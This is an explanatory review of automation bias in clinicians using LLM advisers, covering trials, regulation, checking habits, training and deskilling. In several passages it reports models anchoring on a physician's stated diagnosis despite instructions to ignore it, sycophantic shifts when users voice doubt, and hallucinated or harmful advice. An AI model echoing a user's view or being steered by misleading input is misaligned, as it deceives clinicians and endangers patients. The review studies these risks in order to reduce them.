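According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below the benchmark accuracy in the note, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. These invented ratings assume a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

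| Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 94% | 92% | Orange |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 80% | Red |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 87% | Orange |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

The average can hide a disagreement between the models. In the third row, one model's confidence is well below the others', but the light is the same as in the first row, where all three have fairly high confidence. If two models give 95%, the light turns red only when the third gives less than 65%.

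The 7.6-point gain averages three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice, so it can't show whether physicians became more selective or just more suspicious. It could reflect a gain of 15.2 points on the flawed cases and no change on the sound ones, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.3.

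The trial also cannot separate the effects of the note and the light, because every physician in the treatment group got both. The note might have made physicians warier of all the recommendations, while the light pointed to particular ones. Their effects may also depend on each other, since a rating of 80% looks less reassuring to a reader who knows that the model's usual accuracy is 85%. Separating the effects would take four groups, given the note only, the light only, both or neither.

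A more basic weakness is that the three raters may miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of wrong recommendations independently, all three will miss the same one only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but if they always miss the same ones, that rises to 30% and the two extra models add nothing. GPT-5.1 is also the adviser as well as one of the raters. In the trial it rated errors that researchers had inserted, whereas in ordinary use it would rate its own mistakes, which it is presumably more likely to miss, so the trial may overstate how well the method works.

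An error that all three raters miss could be more dangerous than one with no rating, because a physician who has learned that red signals a problem may check less carefully when the rating is orange. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study missed events that their monitoring aid failed to report.

False alarms would also be more common outside the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark a real error. When one in ten is wrong, only 31% of red lights do (8 of every 26), and physicians might reasonably start to ignore them.

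### Who gives an opinion first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI answers first. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour for up to six of the vignettes from Goh and colleagues' trial. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt. In both groups, it could also compare the two opinions and criticize each diagnosis.

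| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| The same physicians, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

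The trial does not show that the AI should always go first. Its answers contained no planted errors, and it scored 12 points higher than physicians working without it, so moving physicians towards its view would usually have helped. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12. With a weaker model, scores could fall more often than they rise. About 96% of physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, which is helpful only when the recommendations are right.

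Whether the physician or the AI answers first, the other may anchor on that answer. Everett and colleagues found clear signs that the AI anchored on the physician when they compared 29 physician-first cases with 29 AI-first cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of physician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Telling the model to disregard the physician's input did not always work.

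This trial provides less evidence that the physicians anchored on the AI. The researchers suggest anchoring mainly because of earlier work in radiology. The 3% figure is some evidence against it, because those physicians saw the AI's five diagnoses before naming their own three, and all three were on the AI's list in only one of 29 cases. They may still have taken one or two from the list.

### Committing before comparing

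The obvious way to keep the physician and the model from influencing each other is to have both commit to an answer before seeing the other's. The physician would enter the findings but not her opinion, and the software would send them to the model and hide the reply until she had recorded her own diagnoses. It would then show both lists. Everett and colleagues' AI-first and physician-first workflows did not do this, because whichever went second could see the other's opinion.

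In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians and CORA each answered without seeing the other's answer, although the study was not designed to test the effect of doing so. The physicians still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them with a wrong one. Committing to an answer first therefore leaves a good deal of automation bias in place. Because no group saw CORA's answer first, the study can't show how much bias committing first removed.

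The software should probably enforce the separation itself, because asking a model to ignore an opinion it has already received is unreliable. There is indirect evidence for this from computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave LLMs code to check for security flaws, along with notes from another program, some of which wrongly described the code as safe. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false. The improvement in a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

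Hiding the physician's diagnosis from the model doesn't fully remove its influence, because the physician still chooses which findings to enter. In the heparin case, the model would still have received a description shaped by the doctor's diagnosis, without the blood pressures. Software that takes findings directly from the patient's record would reduce this problem, as long as it leaves out any diagnosis already written there.

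Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's answer also doesn't resolve disagreements between the two. If a doctor writes "heart attack" and the model ranks aortic dissection first, she learns that the case is less certain than she thought. She then needs a finding that distinguishes the two conditions, and a comparison screen would be more useful if it named such a finding than if it argued for the model's choice.

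### Making clinicians think first

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with lay people recruited online: deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting for the suggestion, and having to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

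Everett and colleagues' trial was also a partial test of cognitive forcing with physicians. Those who had to answer first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. This difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour a day for a doctor who consulted an AI on 20 patients. The physicians showed no sign of disliking the extra work, since 98% of those who answered first enjoyed using the tool, compared with 96% of the others. However, they had volunteered for a one-hour paid study and might feel differently at the end of a long clinic.

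Requiring a first answer has another drawback if it makes people cling to what they wrote. That could explain why the physicians who answered first scored lower on final diagnoses and next steps. Clinging to a first answer would raise RSR and lower RAIR, which helps only when the model is fairly weak or its errors are especially harmful. Requiring one therefore probably makes more sense for a new diagnosis or a dangerous drug than for every routine question.

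### A listening assistant in simulated consultations

In most of these experiments, physicians read a finished case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid gathered the facts themselves by talking to an AI program that played the patient. Each saw 20 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the physicians had no AI assistant and no reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

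Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (an adjusted gain of 12.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right more often by 9.2 points, but this gain could have been due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

The assistant also ran in the consultations without AI, with its suggestions hidden from the physicians. Physicians who followed a suggestion can therefore be distinguished from those who would have reached the same answer anyway, which is not possible in many other studies. The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched one the assistant rated highly likely. The totals for correct suggestions are based on the assumption that the assistant was right whenever the researchers did not count it as wrong.

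| Assistant's suggestion | Match when physicians couldn't see it | Match when they could | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 17.6 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 16.4 points |

On these figures, the display made physicians more likely to agree with the assistant by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the assistant was right more often than wrong, and physicians seem to have been no better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. The estimates rest on small numbers. After adjustment, the increase in agreement with wrong suggestions was 17.0 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true increase may be close to zero or twice as large. Still, it would be a mistake for designers to wait for statistical significance before worrying about it.

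Physicians made the same mistake as the assistant 40% of the time even when its answers were hidden from them. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore attribute to the AI many errors that physicians would have made without it.

The benefit depended on how hard the case was. The assistant raised top-three accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because the researchers measured difficulty by how often the unassisted physicians failed. A case on which those few physicians were merely unlucky would count as hard and then seem to improve with AI. The result is therefore weaker evidence for showing suggestions only on hard cases than it first appears, and doing so would also require software that can recognise a hard case in advance.

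### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the notes to an LLM and returned advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of the responses, which came from GPT-4o.

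Fifty responses (3.4%) contained hallucinated content. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Potentially harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 responses (7.8%), and most were unrelated to hallucination. The usual problems were an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. The reviewers had major safety concerns about 37 of the 115.

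Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) in full or in part. The advice removed or reduced an existing risk in only 118 encounters, which the researchers put at 22% of the occasions when it could have helped. Taken at face value, these rates are the opposite of what a good design should achieve.

But the comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, but had to change her plan to benefit from good advice. In 62% of all encounters, clinicians made no changes in response to the AI. Inertia would therefore produce much the same figures as a preference for bad advice. The pattern is still a safety problem, because the main purpose of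 a second opinion is to catch existing mistakes.

Penda replaced the button in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which checks the notes in the background whenever a clinician finishes an important part, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or leave unopened. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

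Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave red warnings for gaps in the history that were reasonable to point out but too common to act on. Penda relaxed that threshold because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts too often.

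This arrangement partly solves the problem of order. The clinician writes first, so the AI can't anchor her initial thinking. The AI also receives her notes on the history and examination before she enters a diagnosis, so its early comments are more independent than its later ones. Once she enters the diagnosis, her opinion becomes part of the AI's input, which creates risks of sycophancy and content steering.

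In a study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in that group. Clinicians may have learned to take better histories, or just what to write to avoid warnings. The authors work for Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, but independent physicians judged the errors.

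In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the AI tool. They followed patients of 103 officers for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups worked in different mixes of clinics. One busy clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

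Reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7. So the AI improved the notes, and probably some decisions, but had no clear effect on recovery. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. An effect on recovery is hard to detect because most patients in primary care get better anyway.

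Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and how clinicians responded to them. They rated 918 warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 82 neutral or unsafe warnings, the other 634 concerned good advice. Under-reliance was therefore by far the larger problem here, although the experts had only the records, and a clinician may know that a patient can't afford a test or has refused it.

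Some clinicians did benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with making her act on it. The officer said she would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool helped her avoid an error of omission, which she might have made if its design had aimed only at making users distrust AI.

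### What regulators require

In the United States, rules on automation bias help determine which software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. This final guidance, issued on January 29, replaced a version from January 6 and is not legally binding.

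The FDA guidance warns of commission and omission errors, and says automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, and the FDA treats it as a device. This would probably include a product designed to advise on heparin for a suspected heart attack.

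Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January 6 version, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but the concern now has much better support, including two randomised trials with LLMs and planted errors.

Cooley also notes that the FDA dropped its 2022 position that exempt software had to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. This change may not weaken the safeguard, because several options do not protect a clinician who reads only the first. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when they came at the top of a list of five than when they came alone.

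The FDA's advice that software should point out missing or unexpected patient information is more useful for designers. In the heparin case, the message "no blood pressures entered for either arm" would have been more helpful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The weak point of the fourth criterion is the assumption that clinicians will rely less on a recommendation if they can review its basis. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed every citation and were still likely to accept a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets the criterion. These tests could include wrong recommendations and count how many users accept them.

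The FDA has not settled how it will regulate generative AI in particular. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on assessing risk, evaluating products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. By November it had received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

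Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use may fall outside these rules, even if doctors use it every day.

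These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The rules for high-risk products were due to take full effect by August 2, 2027, but the EU has postponed them. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in medical devices. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same date for the wider group of products that includes medical devices.

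Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, which is easier to provide than protection against it. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs. A manufacturer would have little reason to expect better results from meeting the requirement with a one-sentence warning on the login screen.

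## Checking habits and training

A general chatbot doesn't give a doctor a warning signal or hide its answer until she has recorded her own. She can reproduce some of these safeguards by changing how she asks questions and checks answers, though most of the evidence that this helps is indirect.

### Six habits

| Habit | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a diagnosis before asking | Anchoring on the model's answer | Tested in clinicians, with no clear benefit |
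| Ask a neutral question before revealing that diagnosis | Sycophancy and content steering | Tested on models only |
| Ask again in the opposite wording | Framing effects and chance variation | Tested on models only |
| Ask what would count against the answer | Premature closure | Reasoned from other findings |
| Open the cited source | Citations that only seem to support the answer | Reasoned from other findings |
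| Check doses and irreversible steps separately | The most harmful commission errors | Reasoned from other findings |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw it first, although the trial included no planted errors for them to resist. A better reason to write a diagnosis down first is that it leaves a record. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the screen can easily believe she thought so all along. If she wrote "heart failure" a minute earlier, she can see that she changed her mind and ask which finding changed it.

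A clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind should leave it out of her first question. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, including a clinician's incorrect list of diagnoses made GPT-4o far less likely to name the right disease, though accuracy fell less in newer models. She should ask the question in a new conversation, because the model also uses earlier messages, and remove any diagnosis from notes she pastes in.

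This may feel unnatural to clinicians who turn to AI for reassurance. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Nine used AI to verify an assessment they had already made, and one of them said they "really just want it confirmed". The model is more likely to confirm that assessment if the question contains it.

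Asking a question again in the opposite wording mostly exposes chance variation in the model's answers. Yun and colleagues' experiment suggests that repeating the question unchanged would reveal most of the same conflicts. If the two answers conflict, the recommendation is unsettled, but agreement is weak evidence that it is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 90% of runs will give it twice in a row 81% of the time.

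Asking what counts against an answer should lead the doctor to recheck the patient's findings, such as the antibodies that did not fit ALS in the planted-error trial. "Are you sure?" can prompt the model to change its answer, as happened when simulated patients expressed mild doubt. It is more useful to ask "Which of her findings don't fit, and which test would settle it?" because the doctor can compare the reply with the chart. A model can produce plausible objections to a correct diagnosis, so an objection should count only if the patient really has the finding it names.

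A doctor who opens a source should look for the sentence that answers her question. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned most of their correct answers when CORA gave a wrong answer that a citation seemed to support. Every physician in the study had to rate the passages, so the study can't show how much better they did than people who never open a source.

The last habit is to check the plan separately, even when the diagnosis is correct. Residents in Atman and colleagues' study sometimes classified a breast finding correctly but still followed the AI to the wrong next step. The doctor should look up the dose in a formulary and also check whether the patient has a reason not to receive the drug at all.

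### One case through the full sequence

In this invented case, a 52-year-old woman has felt tired and dizzy for two months and has lost 6 kg. She takes sertraline, an antidepressant. Her blood pressure is 95/60 and falls when she stands. Her sodium is low (124 mmol/L) and her potassium is high (5.7 mmol/L).

Her doctor suspects that the sertraline is making her body retain water, which dilutes the sodium. The usual treatment is to stop the drug and restrict fluids. But she has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that maintain blood pressure and salt, so restricting her fluids could be dangerous. The model's replies and the times are also invented.

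| Step | What the doctor does | What she learns | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes "low sodium from sertraline; restrict fluids" | She now has a first answer to compare | 1 |
| 2 | Opens a new conversation, enters all the findings and the drug, and asks what could explain them | The model puts sertraline first and Addison's disease third | 2 |
| 3 | Asks whether restricting fluids is safe and, in another new conversation, whether it is unsafe | One answer approves it with monitoring, and the other advises against it because of her blood pressure | 2 |
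| 4 | Asks which findings don't fit the sertraline explanation and which test would settle it | High potassium and low blood pressure don't fit, and a cortisol test would help | 1 |
| 5 | Opens the cited guideline | Doctors should rule out adrenal failure before blaming the drug | 3 |
| 6 | Drops the fluid restriction, arranges hospital care that day and checks the safe rate of sodium correction in the hospital protocol | Sodium can rise quickly once treatment starts, and too fast a rise can permanently damage the brain | 3 |

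The whole sequence takes 12 minutes. At step 2, the model gave the same wrong diagnosis as the doctor, although she had not revealed hers, so a neutral question would not have been enough. The fourth step was the most useful. It took a minute and pointed to two results she already had. A doctor who had thought longer about the potassium result might not have needed a model, and a strong model might well have put Addison's disease first.

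Few doctors could do this often. Five patients a day would take an hour. A reasonable rule is to use only steps 1, 2 and 4, about four minutes in all, when three conditions hold:

- The next step is easy to undo.
- The model's neutral answer matches the one she wrote down.
- No important finding remains unexplained.

If any of them fails, she should do the rest. In this case, the potassium and blood pressure would have triggered the full check. A question about a routine dose needs only the formulary.

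She should decide in advance which steps count as hard to undo, since junior clinicians did not catch more hallucinations when the stakes were higher. Her list might include blood thinners, insulin, surgery and sending home a patient with chest pain. Some of these decisions leave no time for 12 minutes of checking. In the heparin case, one question about what would make the drug dangerous could have sent the doctor back to the nurse's notes. The rule is a proposal, and its thresholds come from judgement rather than a trial.

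### What courses teach

AI-literacy courses for clinicians usually cover what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, as in the course planned for the planted-error trial in *Trust or Verify?*. In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao et al. propose a broader set of basic skills that also includes supervising AI agents, protecting patients' privacy and telling patients when AI has been used. They propose that clinicians verify an output by comparing it with the patient's record and the medical evidence, looking for omissions as well as false statements. *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), offers a US national framework for teaching such skills.

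Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 healthcare students in Saudi Arabia for *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*. Three-quarters acknowledged that LLMs can give inaccurate information, but only 18% had attended formal LLM training.

### Good results with good advice

People might cite the trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* as evidence that training helps. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and physicians with GPT-4o scored far higher than those with only conventional resources. In the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar et al. (2025) planned a course of at least 10 hours. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, the physicians completed 20 hours, including practice in recognising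 when the AI is wrong.

Both groups took the course, so the trial measured the benefit of having GPT-4o, not the benefit of the training. The published abstract nevertheless concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education".

A comparison with Goh and colleagues' trial seems to support that conclusion, since the physicians there had not taken such a course and access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. But without AI, they scored much higher than physicians in the Pakistani trial (a median of 74% against an average of 42.6%), so they had much less room to improve. Differences in country, model and the cases physicians finished may also have mattered. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to a course and others to none, then give both groups the same AI.

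LUMS also reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Qazi, who led the study, attributes this to warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed. The result is encouraging because it suggests that many physicians contributed something of their own, but it is indirect evidence that they can reject bad advice. Scores on such cases vary by chance, so even a physician who was usually worse than the AI would sometimes beat it.

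Physicians took 604 seconds per case with the AI and 635 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved without spending extra time, which is good for a busy clinic but gives no sign of lengthy checking. They may have spent less time searching and more time verifying, but the total times can't show this.

High scores with a reliable AI can also hide poor judgement. If the AI is wrong in only one of 20 exam cases, a physician can score 19 by copying every answer. The hypothetical Doctor A outscored the more sceptical Doctor B until both used a weaker model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course, and errors planted in the AI's answers still lowered their scores.

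### Warnings and practice for students

A reminder on the screen is a much simpler form of training. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. The student then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

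Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Applied to the 15.3% rate, that interval corresponds to a switching rate of about 8% to 32% with the warning, so the trial found no sign of an effect but could have missed a fairly large one.

Kıyak and colleagues measured the influence of the advice with a standard formula:

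Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it fully. The students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so nobody could move part of the way, and the average score is the share who switched. It was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. The researchers conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it.

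This limits how far the result applies to clinicians who trust AI too much, because they have more room to change. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not clearly a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning made anyone more selective. The warning may have prompted some thought, since among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who were not (p = 0.059).

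In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller exercise with 185 second-year students who had not yet started clinical rotations. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94.

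Students with the weakest first answers gained most, but some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway, and no comparison group tried again without AI. Students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who got worse and those who got better both rated it as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Students could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but their ratings didn't reliably show whether it had helped.

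Some students may know too little to judge an explanation. A news summary by EndoAI (2026) describes a trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations, which often drew a false conclusion from true premises, lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not help. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial by Teng and colleagues, notes that the students were pre-clinical. Without an explanation they scored 21%, about what guessing would give on five-option questions. The trial is a reason for caution about giving AI explanations to beginners, but it provides little evidence about doctors.

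### Practising on planted errors

A course could use planted errors to train clinicians to tell right AI recommendations from wrong ones, an ability that these trials leave in doubt. Learners would answer a case, see an AI recommendation, decide whether to change their answer and then find out whether the recommendation was right. The feedback would also name the finding that should have decided their answer. Learners may gain very little from outcomes alone, since physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues still believed useless labels after seeing what happened to 60 patients.

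The course would also need many sound recommendations. If most were wrong, learners could score well by rejecting everything, and they would leave with a habit that harms patients when the AI is right. Teachers should therefore report RAIR and RSR separately. They should also include omissions and citations that don't settle the question, because learners who have practised only on false statements may not look for what is missing. Teachers should tell learners that errors are rarer in practice, so that they don't return to the clinic expecting half of the advice to be wrong.

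Such an exercise needs many cases to grade individuals. Suppose a learner's true RSR is 65%. With 20 cases in which her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, her measured score could be off by about 21 points either way by chance. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, getting those 20 cases would take about 29 planted errors, or 58 cases in total if half contain an error. A single session with six vignettes is therefore too short to certify that someone is safe, though it can start a good discussion.

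Practice in spotting errors also can't replace medical knowledge. Sánchez writes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. One of the German trainees said of noticing a wrong answer, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge."

### Does regular use weaken unaided skill?

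That knowledge could decline if clinicians rely on AI every day. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, summarises three risks named in a 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Deskilling is losing a skill the physician already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI did the task first. Mis-skilling is absorbing the AI's errors into one's own reasoning.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy and does not involve an LLM. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that after the software arrived in late 2021, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, and that the researchers compared examinations done without AI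 in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

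Differences between the patients might explain the decline in detection. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. However, the later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this difference should have raised detection. The decline remained after adjustment for sex and age. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

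A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

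| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better with the AI, but after adjustment their later unaided results were no different from their first ones. The experienced group did not change significantly at any stage, but the confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp after using AI includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

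Both studies may be right. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline confined to small growths. The Polish doctors also still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who is used to AI may search less actively on a day without it, then recover after stopping permanently. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, which fits this idea but does not test it.

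The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance about trainees. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no group that learned without AI throughout, so it can't show whether the trainees would have improved more without it, which is the comparison needed to detect never-skilling.

Other commentators are divided. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". Sánchez considers the Polish result a warning signal, but notes that it comes from a single study that is open to confounding. All of this research concerns finding polyps on video. Diagnosing from a patient's history draws on different skills, which might fade faster, more slowly or not at all.

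### Why a checker needs the skill

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports an argument that some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said the technology improved over time until they could handle many complications without open surgery.

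The comparison works if AI eventually handles its own failures. Until then, clinicians use the same knowledge to check a diagnosis as to make one. In the experiment described by Columbia DBMI, clinicians with more experience were more resistant to wrong AI advice. That does not prove that losing skill lowers resistance, but the two are probably related.

A decline in a doctor's own skill could also be hard to see in her accuracy with AI. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctor accepts all of its right answers, and would herself be right in 70% of the cases it gets wrong. If she keeps 65% of those right answers when the AI contradicts her, she corrects between four and five of its ten errors, and her accuracy with AI is about 94.6%. If her own accuracy on those cases falls to 50%, her accuracy with AI falls to about 93.3%. That is a drop of only 1.3 points, but the number of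 patients with a wrong diagnosis rises by almost a quarter.

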